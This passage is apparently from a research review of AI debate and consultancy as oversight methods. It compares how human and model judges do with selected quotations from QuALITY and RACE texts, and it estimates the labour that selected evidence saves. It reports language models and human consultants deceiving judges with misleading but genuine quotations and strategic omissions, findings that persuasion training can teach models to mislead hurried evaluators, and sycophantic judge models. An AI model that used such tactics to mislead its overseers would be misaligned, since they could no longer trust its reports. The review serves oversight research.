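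The program ignores anything the debater puts in ordinary quotation marks without the markers, so the judge should treat those words as unverified too.

This kind of check takes little computation and catches most made-up quotations, but it can reject a fair quotation and accept a misleading one. A quotation fails if one word is wrong or if the debater leaves out the middle of a sentence, even if dots mark the gap. Removing punctuation can let a misleading quotation pass. In an invented example, the program would treat "The captain, said the pilot, was a coward" and "The captain said the pilot was a coward" as identical, although the coward is the captain in the first and the pilot in the second.

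Labels also help only if the judge pays attention to them. Khan and colleagues found that judge models sometimes believed unverified quotations even though they were told not to.

### Genuine quotations that mislead

A program that matches quotes against the story can confirm that a line appears there, but not that it supports the debater's claim. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family is travelling together. One side says the family are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and the other says they want to make money.

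The first debater claims that the story explicitly describes a missionary endeavour, but quotes only a character, Reba, looking forward to building a community and having more babies. The second claims that the story explicitly gives money as the motive, and quotes the grandfather's complaint that his relatives are waiting to inherit the hundred million dollars he made. Both quotations can pass a quotation check, but neither gives a reason for the family's journey. A judge can notice this without the story by comparing each quotation with the claim beside it.

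Omissions are much harder to detect. A consultant arguing for a wrong answer can quote several real lines that seem to support it and leave out the one that disproves it. The judge can ask for evidence on the other side, but if the consultant provides none, it may not exist or the consultant may be hiding it.

Khan and colleagues read the consultancies that judges got wrong and found that in 74% of them the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant with the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies, or about 13 cases.

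An opponent has a reason to quote the missing line, which reduces this problem, so most mistakes in debates had a different cause. Khan and colleagues attribute 67% of them to poor choice of quotations by the debater with the right answer. Often the story contained a line that would have settled the question, but the debater didn't use it. Some debaters repeated an earlier quotation instead of adding a new one. A debate protects the judge from omissions only if the debater with the right answer is good at finding evidence.

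Judges' accuracy in consultancy also depends heavily on how well the consultant can deceive them. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants arguing for a wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at deception. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for a right one, possibly because its lies were clumsy enough to notice. When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were right 80% of the time in consultancy and 78% in debate, so debate had no advantage.

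Khan and colleagues then found that a judge model became less accurate when they made their consultants more persuasive, but more accurate when they made their debaters more persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues cite a related finding by Wen and colleagues (2024) that training models to win approval from people who have little time to check their work can teach the models to mislead those people.

### What the quotations add to the arguments

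The most direct test is still Khan and colleagues' comparison, in which a judge model did best with quotations alone. They used quotations and arguments together in their experiments with people, because they thought this was more natural to read. The evidence for human judges who can't see the story is therefore indirect.

In a survey, 13 of Khan and colleagues' 21 judges said they relied mostly on quotations (five others didn't reply). People don't always know what persuaded them, but this fits the error analysis, where the main problem was the wrong choice of quotation. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive AI debaters used more and longer verified quotations, but those debaters were generally more capable models, so they may have won for other reasons.

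More quotation does not always lead to better judgments. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants showed the judge 5.8% of the story on average and debaters only 3.5%, but judges were ten points less accurate after a consultancy than after a debate. The researchers suggest that debaters need less quotation because a claim becomes more credible when an opponent has had the chance to refute it and failed. A simpler explanation is that the judge in a debate sees quotations for both answers, while a consultant quotes mainly in favour of one.

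Showing a judge both sides' cases without letting either side reply can separate these explanations. Arnesen and colleagues did this with a judge model, calling it double consultancy, and it closed most of the gap in accuracy between ordinary consultancy and debate. Most of debate's advantage in their experiment therefore came from seeing a case for each answer rather than from rebuttals. The cases included arguments as well as quotations, so the test doesn't show that quotations alone are enough. But Perez and colleagues' judges also did well with one sentence for each answer and no argument.

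### Why debate helped here and not in 2022

In the 2022 experiments, Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and snippets for both answers. The later experiments, by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, tested whether a judge without the story does better with two opposing advisers than with one. Two advisers can easily lead to better judgments than one even if arguments add nothing for a judge who has the story and snippets, because the second adviser also brings a second set of quotations.

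Michael and colleagues' debates contained about 980 characters of quotation on average, similar to the snippets in the 90-second experiment, which came to at most about 1,200. Judges were right 84% of the time in the debates but only about 73% with the snippets, even though the judges with snippets also had the story for 90 seconds. The difference must come from the judges, the questions, the time or the arguments, because hiding the story can't have helped.

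The questions are one likely reason. Both later studies used only questions that every untimed reader in the original QuALITY tests had answered correctly, and arguing for the right answer is easier when the story clearly supports it. Parrish and colleagues, by contrast, included wrong options that had tempted careful readers, and arguments reduced accuracy most on questions where only careful readers had been tempted. However, both later studies also left out questions that readers thought needed very little of the story, which should have made single quotations less decisive.

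Michael and colleagues believe that their judges benefited from being able to ask questions, which the 2022 judges could not do. Khan and colleagues tested this directly and found that people were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. This surprised them, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is unclear. Questions may help when human debaters answer them, but judges evidently don't need them to do well.

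There is also little evidence that extra rounds help. In Khan and colleagues' tests of debates with up to six rounds, judge models were most accurate after one or two, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly worse after the second. However, Michael and colleagues report that in 25% of the debates judged incorrectly, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. To know whether stopping early caused those mistakes, one would also need to know how often judges who stopped after one round were right.

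Better judges and debaters may also help explain why debate seemed to fail in one set of studies and succeed in the other. Most of Michael and colleagues' participants had competitive debating experience, and judges learned the right answer after every debate. Their two best judges made no mistakes in 36 debates. The judges in the 90-second experiment were online workers with little financial reason to take longer over a question. However, the 2022 follow-up used carefully chosen judges who lost money for wrong answers, and arguments still didn't help them. The best explanation remains the difference in what the judges already had in front of them.

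### Results with judge models since 2024

Researchers can run thousands of debates with judge models, but the results are weaker evidence about human judges. In Khan and colleagues' main test, GPT-4-Turbo as a judge was right 48% of the time with the question alone, 54% after consultancy, 76% after debate and 92.5% with the full text. Corrected retention is 62% for debate and 13% for consultancy. People did much better after consultancy (78%), so a judge model can exaggerate the disadvantage of having only one adviser.

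Models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sided with a consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. A judge that agrees this often can be right at most 78% of the time, even if it accepts every correct answer. The researchers trained the judge on human decisions from the two earlier studies to reduce this tendency and make its stated probabilities more accurate.

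They then trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to win debates against copies of itself about QuALITY-HARD questions. The training rewarded arguments for persuading the judge and did not use the answer key. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with debates between copies of the trained model than with debates from before the training, a small but clearly significant gain. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not improve the judge's accuracy in this way. Both results fit Khan and colleagues' finding that persuasion is more useful when someone argues back, although the judge still could not read the story itself.

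In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate with nothing hidden from the judge. Their judge models saw a programming or logic problem, a stronger model's proposed solution and, in some trials, a critic's opinion of it. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right solutions and a score for recognising wrong ones. Adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. So debate can help a judge who has all the information, at least on these tasks.

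The criticism helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism. In the two pairings without a benefit, the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference. A useful critic could point to an input on which the program fails. The judge could work through that input, as it could check a good quotation, without trusting the critic or following a long argument.

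## How much time selected passages save

How much time selected evidence saves depends on what is counted. A judge may read less and decide faster while the total labour rises, because someone had to read the text to choose the evidence. Perez and colleagues counted only the sentences people read. Michael and colleagues counted characters of quotation and took points off for extra rounds, and Bowman and colleagues set a five-minute limit. The 90-second experiment by Parrish and colleagues is the most useful for calculating total labour, because they timed their judges and also estimated how long their writers worked.

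### One reading for twenty questions

Snippets appear to save about two-thirds of the judge's time. Pang and colleagues' untimed readers took 50 to 60 minutes to read a text and answer its 20 questions, or about 3 minutes per question. Individually, they agreed with the accepted answer 91.2% of the time. Judges with snippets took a median of 54 seconds once the story appeared and were right about 73% of the time.

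However, the two times don't cover the same work. After each question, the untimed readers also rated whether it was clear, how much of the text it required and which wrong option was the most tempting, so their 50 to 60 minutes cover 80 prompts, not 20. The 54 seconds leave out reading the question and its options, which takes about 8 seconds for a typical question with two options.

More importantly, the untimed readers read each text once and used it for 20 questions. To find the cost of a single question, one needs to know how long the reading took. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English fiction at 260 words per minute and non-fiction at 238. An average QuALITY text has roughly 4,100 words and is usually fiction, so reading it takes about 16 minutes. That leaves 39 minutes of a 55-minute session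 for the prompts, or about 2 minutes for each question and its ratings. If answering the question takes half of that, then:

time per question = 16 minutes / number of questions + 1 minute

A careful reader needs about 17 minutes if there is only one question about the story, but less than 2 minutes per question if there are 20. A judge with snippets needs about a minute in both cases. The snippets therefore save 94% of the judge's time on a single question and only 44% when 20 questions share a story. (If answering takes the full 2 minutes, the second figure rises to 64%, and the first hardly changes.)

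The judge with snippets also makes about three times as many mistakes, despite choosing between two options instead of four. Some of this gap is due to the questions, which all had a tempting wrong option. A majority vote of three judges with snippets could reduce the errors. If the judges made mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 82% of the time, for 3 minutes of work per question. For a single question, this would save about 14 minutes compared with having one person read the story. For a story with 20 questions, having one person read it would be quicker and more accurate.

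### The cost of choosing the snippets

These figures leave out the time writers spent choosing the snippets. Parrish and colleagues estimate that a writer needed about an hour per story to produce an average of 14.2 arguments with snippets. Each writer defended only one option per question, so every story took two writers and about two hours of work. That comes to 8.5 minutes per question, eight times as long as the judgment.

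The table shows how the total changes with the number of questions. It is based on each writer spending 16 minutes reading the story and then about 3 minutes on each argument, which adds up to the estimated hour. All times are minutes of human work per question.

| Questions about the story | Careful reader | Judge with snippets | Judge with snippets, plus two writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 1.0 | 38.9 |
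| 5 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 13.6 |
| 14 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 8.8 |

When both writers' time is counted, selected evidence takes more labour than careful reading in every row. This comparison is partly unfair to the snippets, since the hour also covers writing the arguments, which didn't help. But leaving out the arguments would not change the result, because two writers need 32 minutes just to read the story, and a careful reader could read it and answer 14 questions in 30 minutes. Even if one writer chose the snippets for both options, that writer would have to do the reading that the judge avoids.

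Pay in the two projects followed a similar pattern. Pang and colleagues paid an average of $14.63 for a completed set of 20 questions, or 73 cents per question. A judge with snippets earned about 44 cents per question, but the two writers together earned about $3.60 per question, including bonuses. These figures exclude platform fees. In Parrish and colleagues' follow-up, new writers spent about another hour per story on counter-arguments, which roughly doubled the cost of preparing the material without making judges more accurate.

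Human selection can still be worthwhile if many people use the same evidence. If every judge answers all the questions about a story, each one saves the 16 minutes of reading, so eight judges together save slightly more than the two hours spent on selection. Selection can also make sense when the selector's time is cheaper than the judge's, or when the selector has read the text anyway. For example, a junior lawyer who has studied a contract to answer a question can mark the relevant clauses for a senior colleague with little extra work.

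The case for human selection is much weaker if the alternative is a hurried judge who only searches the story. Snippets shortened the median judgment by 15 seconds in the 90-second experiment, so it would take about 34 judgments per question to make up for the 8.5 minutes of writing. The better reason to supply snippets in that setting is that they improved accuracy by 5 to 8 points.

### When a model chooses the evidence

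A language model can read a story and copy out passages in seconds, which removes most of the time people spend selecting them. The human work then falls to roughly the judge's one minute, provided that the model's passages are as useful as the writers' were. This would save almost 16 minutes of human work if a story has one question, but less than a minute per question if it has 20.

*Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) provides some evidence of such savings. Workers who judged the truthfulness of statements from model-written summaries of the evidence took significantly less time than workers in the other version of the task and performed comparably. Workers in both versions got faster with practice, so a study of this kind has to make sure that one condition doesn't have more experienced workers than the other.

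A summary is riskier than a quotation, though, because a program cannot check a summary by matching words. A judge who sees only the summary may be unable to notice that it has changed the meaning.

The model may leave out an important passage, so someone may want to check a sample of judgments against the full text. If a careful reader rechecks one in ten, at 17 minutes each, the average time per question rises from 1 minute to 2.7, which is still 84% less than having someone read the story for every question. Most of that time is spent on checking, and how much checking is necessary depends on how often the model leaves out important passages.

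The amount of text a model selects also matters more for human readers than for models. Jayraj and colleagues' system gave models about 2,000 tokens from each QuALITY text, or roughly 1,500 words, which a person would need about 6 minutes to read. This is much less than 16 minutes but far more than five short snippets would take, so a system that works well for models may still be too slow for human judges.

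### Highlighting passages in the full text

Other researchers have timed people who could read a whole document with some passages already highlighted. This resembles the time-limited condition, except that the readers had no time limit.

Wilson, Schaub and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites’ Privacy Policies*, asked online workers nine questions about each privacy policy, such as whether the website shares users' location. Without highlighted paragraphs, workers took an average of 24 minutes per policy, or 2.7 minutes per question. Law and public policy students took 31 minutes. In a second study, a program highlighted the paragraphs most likely to be relevant to each question.

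The highlights slightly reduced the time without affecting accuracy. According to the *Corrigendum for “Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites’ Privacy Policies”*, workers matched the students on 63 of 64, 64 of 66 and 61 of 63 answers in the study's three conditions, one of which had no highlights. These scores are all close to 100%, so highlights could hardly have improved them. They also cover only questions on which at least 80% of workers agreed, so any harm on the more confusing questions would not appear in them. The corrigendum also withdraws a claim that highlighting made the task seem easier.

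Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) deliberately tested both good and bad highlights in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*. Workers decided whether a product review was about a book, or whether a scientific abstract met a criterion such as describing technology for online social interaction. Other workers had produced most of the highlights, and two researchers had rated how useful they were.

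| Task | Documents with useful highlights | Median time without highlights | Median time with highlights | Median accuracy without | Median accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 100% | 15.6 s | 9.5 s | 94% | 94% |
| Technology abstracts, six per page | 83% | 23.4 s | 13.1 s | 67% | 67% |
| Technology abstracts, 12 pages of three | 83% | 31.5 s | 20.7 s | 67% | 67% |

Good highlights saved 34 to 44% of the time on these tasks but did not make workers more accurate. They saved almost no time when workers had to find out whether a study involved older adults, probably because phrases such as "aged 60 and older" are easy to spot without help. The 44% saving may be somewhat misleading. Only 23% of the workers assigned to that task without highlights went on to do it, compared with 41% of those with highlights, so the two groups may have differed in patience or ability.

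Misleading highlights can make workers' judgments much worse. For the technology abstracts, Ramírez and colleagues calculated F1, a score that falls when workers miss relevant papers or accept irrelevant ones. It was 0.717 without highlights and 0.744 with good ones. When none of a worker's documents had useful highlights, the score on those with misleading highlights was 0.333. When a third of the documents had useful highlights, it was 0.178. The abstracts with misleading highlights may have been harder, which would exaggerate the effect, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large drop.

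Workers whose highlights were all useless were also fast. Their median time on the technology abstracts was 18.5 seconds, compared with 32.5 seconds for workers with no highlights. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that these workers learned to ignore the highlighted text and look elsewhere. Since people can speed up even when the evidence is bad, a shorter judging time doesn't show that the evidence is good.

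The study also tested highlights from three programs, two that summarise texts and one that answers questions. Between 18% and 62% of their highlights were useful, depending on the program and the task. All three saved time on the technology abstracts, but F1 fell from 0.733 to about 0.68. The programs date from 2018 and 2019, and current models would probably choose better passages.

However, one of their failures could easily recur. The question-answering program highlighted text even when the abstract contained no relevant evidence, which sometimes misled workers. An evidence agent assigned to a wrong answer is also designed to select text even when there is no relevant evidence.

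### Fact-checking briefs

Highlights mostly saved time, but selected evidence can also improve accuracy when people would otherwise have to search for it themselves. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), Fan, Piktus and colleagues gave people briefs containing background material about a claim before they checked it. The most useful kind of brief broke the claim into about three questions and answered each, usually with an extract from a web page. Answers in the human-written briefs averaged 44 words, so reading all three takes about half a minute.

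Paid online workers with such briefs were 10% more accurate and slightly faster than workers with only a search bar. Unpaid volunteers with the briefs were 4% more accurate and about 20% faster.

One claim was that the University of Wisconsin-Madison basically invented Social Security, the US public pension system, and that Franklin Roosevelt got the idea there. A program that retrieved a single Wikipedia passage chose one about Francis Townsend, who popularised a different pension plan in 1933. The passage is on the right topic but doesn't mention Wisconsin. The brief with questions included one about who invented Social Security, and the answer given was political scientists at the university who developed a proposal in 1934. Both texts would take about the same time to read, but only the second directly addresses the claim.

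The human-written briefs improved accuracy the most, but their writers had first read a professional fact-check of the same claim. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that such a check takes between 15 minutes and a day. Writing briefs this way was sensible for collecting a model's training examples, but it would not save labour, because the claim had already been checked. The fairer test is the model they trained on these examples, which wrote the questions, searched the web and extracted the answers itself. Its briefs improved accuracy less than the human-written ones but more than the other kinds.

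### Documents that take hours to read

The saving could be much larger for documents longer than a QuALITY story. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has 503 four-option questions about material such as financial reports, novels and computer code. The median length is 54,000 words, which would take almost four hours to read at Brysbaert's rate for non-fiction. Human experts could search the files and were allowed to give up after 15 minutes. They were right 53.7% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and said they didn't know the answer to 8% of the questions.

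In 15 minutes, a person can read about 3,600 words, or 7% of a document of median length. Most experts stopped sooner, with median times of 6.1 to 8.9 minutes across the six types of task, perhaps because a flat fee of 25 yuan per question gave them little reason to continue. On questions about several academic papers at once, they took a median of 6.1 minutes and were right only 22% of the time, no better than guessing.

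The way the questions were selected makes the experts look somewhat worse than they were. If an expert answered correctly within 3 minutes, Bai and colleagues sent the question back to its author to make it harder. They rejected about 7% of submissions for being too easy and 8% for other faults. Counting the easy questions as answered correctly would raise the experts' accuracy from 53.7% to about 57%. The result still suggests that many questions about long documents need more than 15 minutes of searching, even by educated people with relevant backgrounds.

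Nobody in this study answered using selected evidence, so it shows how much room there is for improvement but not how much evidence would help. The question writers did have to supply passages supporting the correct answer, but the experts could see them only after answering. Showing such passages to new judges at the start would be an easy way to test selected evidence on documents that take hours to read. A fair test would also need passages for the wrong options, because otherwise the judges could choose the only answer with evidence.

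## Do selected passages help less on harder questions, and why

On short exam passages, a few selected sentences gave people about 70 to 80% of the improvement that the full text would have. On 5,000-word stories, snippets raised accuracy by only about 4 to 10 percentage points. Selected evidence seems to help less when texts are longer and questions harder, but the two experiments measured the benefit differently, and comparisons of harder and easier questions within one experiment are mixed.

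### Putting the results on the same scale

Perez and colleagues measured the gain from selected passages over judges who saw no text, while Parrish and colleagues measured it over judges who had 90 seconds with the story.

The exam passages would have done badly on that second measure. An average RACE passage has about 320 words, which take roughly 75 seconds to read, so a judge with 90 seconds could read all of it, and pointing out three of its sentences would add almost nothing. On this baseline, selected evidence would seem to help more on long texts than on short ones.

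Converting the story results to the exam scale is less certain. Judges with snippets were right about 73% of the time. If they would have scored 60% with the question alone, as Khan and colleagues' judges did, and 89% with unlimited reading time, their corrected retention is 13/29, or 45%. Other plausible floors and ceilings give between 33% and 59%. All of these are below the 69% for RACE and 81% for DREAM, even though the judges could also search the story. Some of the difference between the stories and the exams therefore remains.

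The amount of evidence may explain part of the difference. The selected sentences made up almost a fifth of each exam text, but the snippets made up at most 4% of a story. To show judges a fifth of a typical story, a writer would have to select about 800 words.

One result with long stories does match the exams. In Michael and colleagues' debates, corrected retention was 74 to 80% on HARD questions, although the judge never saw the full story. The quotations don't account for all of this retention, because the judges also read arguments by skilled debaters, and every untimed reader had answered these questions correctly. Still, short quotations can evidently be useful even when the story is long.

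### Harder and easier questions in the same experiment

The clearest evidence that difficulty matters comes from a judge model that could not see the story. Arnesen and colleagues had an early version of their debater model choose which answer to defend on each QuALITY-HARD question in their test. They classified the 66% of questions where it chose the right answer as easy and the rest as hard.

| What the judge model read | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
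|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| A consultant for each answer, rated separately and averaged | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| A consultant for each answer, read together | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

With debate, the judge scored 32.5 points above chance on easy questions and only 15.7 points above chance on hard ones. But replacing one consultant with a debate added 9.0 points in both groups. On easy questions, almost all of that gain came from reading a case for each answer. On hard questions, about two-fifths came from the debate format itself, although there were only about 150 hard questions and this split could be random variation.

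Arnesen and colleagues' measure of difficulty, whether a model would rather defend the wrong answer, also leaves the cause unclear. A model with that preference has probably misunderstood the story, and a closely related model then had to find quotations for the right answer. The judge may have done worse because the debaters chose worse evidence, in which case better quotations would have helped. Human debaters also overlook evidence. In 46% of the errors in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

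Whether selected passages helped less on harder questions in the 90-second experiment depends on how difficulty is defined. Parrish and colleagues' snippets helped more on harder questions if difficulty means low accuracy after 90 seconds with the story, since the largest gain was in the group of questions where unaided judges did worst. They helped less on harder questions if difficulty means the HARD label, because only that same group could contain any EASY questions.

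Perez and colleagues found a benefit that clearly grew with difficulty, but their judge was a model rather than a person. They trained a small BERT model on RACE passages of up to 12 sentences and tested it on passages of at least 27. With the full passage, it was right 44.1% of the time, not much better than a model that saw only the questions and answers (40.2%). With 6 to 12 sentences chosen by competing evidence agents, it reached 50.2%. Randomly chosen sentences gave 44.7%, so shortening the text was not enough. On passages as short as those in its training, the agents' sentences made almost no difference (57.7% at best, compared with 57.4% for the full passage).

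Perez and colleagues also trained a judge model on middle-school questions and tested it on high-school ones. Sentences selected by a BERT search agent raised its accuracy from 50.7% to 53.0% on the high-school questions, and from 66.2% to 67.0% on the middle-school questions. The gains were largest on the question types the model had done worst on with the full passage, while its accuracy fell slightly on simple word-matching questions. They suggest that selecting sentences removes distracting material.

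These gains are slightly overstated because they come from the best of several evidence lengths. More importantly, the judge was a weak model that had not been trained on such texts. A model trained on all of RACE scored 60.0% on the long passages and 63.2% on the high-school questions without selected evidence, so suitable training helped far more than selecting evidence. People were also more accurate with a full exam passage than with selected sentences, which suggests that the extra text rarely distracted them. However, a person with 90 seconds and a 5,000-word story is in a similar position to the untrained model, because neither can make good use of most of the text.

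### Answers that depend on many parts of the text

Snippets might fail on a hard question because the answer depends on details scattered throughout the story. Pang and colleagues asked untimed readers how much of the text a person would need to answer each question correctly.

| Amount of text needed | Share of ratings, HARD | Share of ratings, EASY |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence or two | 18.7% | 26.1% |
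| A long paragraph or two | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| At least a third of the text | 26.1% | 21.7% |

HARD questions need only slightly more context than EASY ones. If snippets were useless for questions that need at least a third of the text and equally helpful for all others, their average benefit on HARD questions would be 94% of their benefit on EASY ones (73.9/78.3). If snippets helped only when a sentence or two is enough, the figure would be 72%.

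The true difference could be larger, because readers hardly agreed about how much text a question needed. The median Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings this noisy make any two groups of questions look more alike than they are.

Comparing QuALITY's HARD and EASY questions also can't show how both differ from exam questions, such as those in RACE. Pang and colleagues told all their question writers to use the whole text, and they warned those whose questions too often needed only a few paragraphs. Scattered evidence may therefore explain more of the difference between QuALITY and RACE than of the difference between HARD and EASY questions.

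The exam results provide little support for this explanation, though. Perez and colleagues report how often people shown a single sentence chose the answer it supported, for several types of RACE question. Averaged over the eight agents, the rate was 38.8% for questions that require reasoning about one sentence and 38.7% for questions that require reasoning across several, compared with 25% when people saw no sentence. These figures combine right and wrong answers and cover only 100 questions, so they don't rule out a difference in accuracy.

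### Excerpts and language models

Pang and colleagues base their own argument for scattered evidence on experiments with language models. A program scored every sentence in a text by its similarity to the question, kept the most similar ones, up to 300 words, and put them back in their original order. Given these excerpts, the best model correctly answered 53.6% of QuALITY's development questions, whose answers are public. Pang and colleagues then had the program score sentences by their similarity to the correct answer instead of the question, which no real system could do. The best score rose to 78.3%, about 15 points below the human score. They concluded that relevant excerpts are not enough and that the questions require reasoning over the full text.

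But a weak model would fall short of people even with perfect excerpts. Longformer, which could read up to 4,096 tokens at once, scored only 39.5% on the test questions when given most of the text. No model came close to human performance, however much text it was given, so we can't tell much from the models' errors about whether the excerpts were missing something.

The 78.3% score may also overstate understanding. The excerpts were chosen for their similarity to the correct answer, so a model can learn to pick whichever option resembles them most. Models trained on QuALITY scored 61 to 78% with these excerpts, while models trained only on RACE scored 52 to 60%. The top score came from one of the smaller models, which also suggests that matching played a part.

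Even if the 78.3% is accepted, it doesn't show that excerpts are worse on harder questions. The same model scored 77.7% on HARD questions and, by subtraction, about 79% on EASY ones. It trailed people by 11 points on HARD questions and by 18 on EASY ones. If HARD answers were much more scattered, the gap should be larger on HARD questions.

More recent models come much closer to people when they read only retrieved passages, so weak reading probably explains much of the shortfall in 2021. But a retrieval program can give a model far more text than five snippets, so this doesn't show that five are enough for a person.

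### Questions with real support for both answers

Some questions remain difficult even when the judge has the relevant lines, because the story supports both answers. While rating the writers' work in their follow-up study with counter-arguments, Parrish and colleagues noticed two kinds of question. Some had one clearly right answer, so its defender could quote decisive facts while the opponent had to lie or take facts out of context. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of the story, and both answers could be correct, although one was better or more complete.

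Parrish and colleagues suspect that these interpretive questions make reading comprehension especially difficult for debate. They don't report how common such questions were or how often judges answered them correctly.

The question about Si Pond's humility shows the problem. The right answer was that Si didn't expect to be seen as a celebrity. Its defender quoted text in which he enjoys a place he had dreamed about while in his spaceship, and is then gratified when a woman is thrilled to meet him. The wrong answer was his quaint behaviour at the banquet, and its defender quoted his view that retiring on very little money was better than making two or three more trips for a higher standard of living.

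All of these lines are in the story. Being content with little money is arguably a better sign of humility than enjoying recognition, so a judge who asks which snippets make Si seem humbler could easily choose the wrong answer. The quotation about retirement doesn't describe his behaviour at the banquet, but the writer could choose only three snippets and may have left out a relevant line. The judge would have to read the banquet scene to be sure.

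Questions like this are common in QuALITY. Pang and colleagues sorted 500 of the questions by the reasoning they seemed to require, and a question could belong to several types. About 28% involved symbolism or interpretation, 33% asked for the best description of someone or something, 31% asked for a reason, and only 2% asked about a place. The share involving interpretation was 30% for HARD questions and 25% for EASY ones, but this difference has a standard error of about 4 points. Pang and colleagues sorted the questions without reading the full stories, so they could have missed cases where the text supports two answers.

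A rarer type of question asks which option is *not* true, for example which one isn't a reason for the narrator to be sceptical of a character called Gorb. The story supports the wrong options, and the writer defending the right one may have nothing to quote. These made up about 5% of the HARD questions in the sample and 2% of the EASY ones.

There is some evidence that selected passages are less persuasive when the question is ambiguous. In Perez and colleagues' RACE results, single sentences persuaded people least on ambiguous questions. Averaged over the eight agents, people chose the supported answer 36.1% of the time on these questions, compared with 42.3% on word-matching questions. Leaving out debatable questions may also have helped judges in the later debate studies. Khan and colleagues, for example, checked by hand that each question and its two answers made sense.

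Interpretation is therefore a more convincing explanation than scattered evidence, at least for exam questions and the 2022 stories. But the proportion of debatable questions is unknown, so we cannot say how much of the problem they cause.

### Questions that defeat a quick search

The way HARD questions were selected may also affect how much snippets help. Pointing a hurried reader to the right paragraph doesn't help if they would misunderstand it or if it doesn't settle the question. But selecting HARD questions removes many that people can answer without snippets.

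An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose hurried readers can answer 50 out of 100 questions without help, 20 more when snippets show them the right lines, and the last 30 only by reading the whole story. Snippets raise their accuracy from 50% to 70%. If a researcher keeps only the 50 questions that hurried readers fail without help, snippets raise accuracy from zero to 40%. The final score is lower on this harder set, but the gain is 40 points instead of 20. In both cases, snippets close 40% of the gap to a perfect score.

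Selecting questions that people fail, then, can explain a small gain only if it also favors questions that remain difficult after someone has pointed out the relevant lines. QuALITY's writers had a reason to produce such questions because they earned a bonus when hurried readers chose a wrong answer. They could mislead those readers by writing a wrong option that fits the first passage a search would find. In the question about the Chevrolet advertisement, for instance, a snippet helps only if it includes the later passage where Sara regrets her first reaction.

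### Time pressure

Parrish and colleagues' pilot suggests that snippets become less useful when judges have more time. Raising the limit from 60 to 120 seconds changed little, and longer limits helped most when judges had the story alone. Extra time seems to let judges find for themselves some of what the snippets would have shown them. This counts against the explanation that snippets do little because judges have no time to check them, since snippets should then help more under longer limits. The five-minute judges in the follow-up were also only 2 to 8 points more accurate than the 90-second judges with snippets.

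Practice had about as much effect as either change. In the 90-second experiment, workers' accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten, whether or not they had snippets. They probably got better at the task in general rather than at using the snippets.

A shortage of a few seconds probably doesn't explain the small gain from snippets. But these results don't show that time is unimportant, because workers in the pilot had little financial reason to use a longer limit, and even five minutes is about a third of the time needed to read a typical story.

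### An experiment that varies difficulty alone

Exam passages and QuALITY stories differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of difficulty. A better experiment would use harder and easier questions about the same stories:

1. Choose stories that have both HARD and EASY questions, and keep only questions that every untimed reader answered correctly.
2. Ask 20 new readers to answer each question after 90 seconds with the story, and use their accuracy as the measure of difficulty. The standard error for one question would be at most 11 points, compared with 22 points for five readers.
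3. Have writers choose two snippets of equal length for every answer option, without telling them which answer is right.
4. Assign other judges at random to one of five conditions: the question alone, snippets alone, the story for 90 seconds, the story and snippets for 90 seconds, or the story with no time limit.
5. Let each judge answer only one question about a story, because the snippets for one question can reveal the answer to another.

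The five conditions would give both corrected retention and the share of the gap closed for the same questions. The last rule excludes many questions, since Khan and colleagues had only 200 questions left to use with people after applying it along with their other criteria.

Suppose snippets improve accuracy by 5 percentage points less on the harder half of the questions than on the easier half. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the experiment would need about 10,500 judgments in total across the two conditions with a 90-second limit. This assumes that accuracy is around 70% and that the judgments are independent. An experiment of this size is feasible, since Parrish and colleagues released about 13,000 judgments across three conditions.

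If the gain does turn out to be smaller on harder questions, further trials could test why by changing one feature at a time.

| Possible cause | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered evidence | Allow 800 words of snippets | The gain rises mainly on harder questions |
| Real support for both answers | Remove questions that careful readers consider debatable | The gains on harder and easier questions become more similar |
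| Poor choice of snippets | Let a second expert who knows the answer replace weak snippets | The gain rises mainly on harder questions |
| Questions written to defeat a search | Use questions from writers who earn no bonus for defeating hurried readers | The gains on harder and easier questions become more similar |
| Time pressure | Allow five minutes | The gain from snippets rises, especially on harder questions |

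Parrish and colleagues released their judgments, so a rough first test could match them with QuALITY's difficulty labels and compare the gain from snippets on HARD and EASY questions without recruiting new judges. The fairest comparison is within the group of questions where only careful readers had found the wrong option tempting, because the other groups contain no EASY questions. If a quarter of the 1,472 questions belong to that group and half of those are HARD, the difference between the two gains would have a standard error of about 4 points, and the test would be likely to detect a difference only if it were about 11 points or more.
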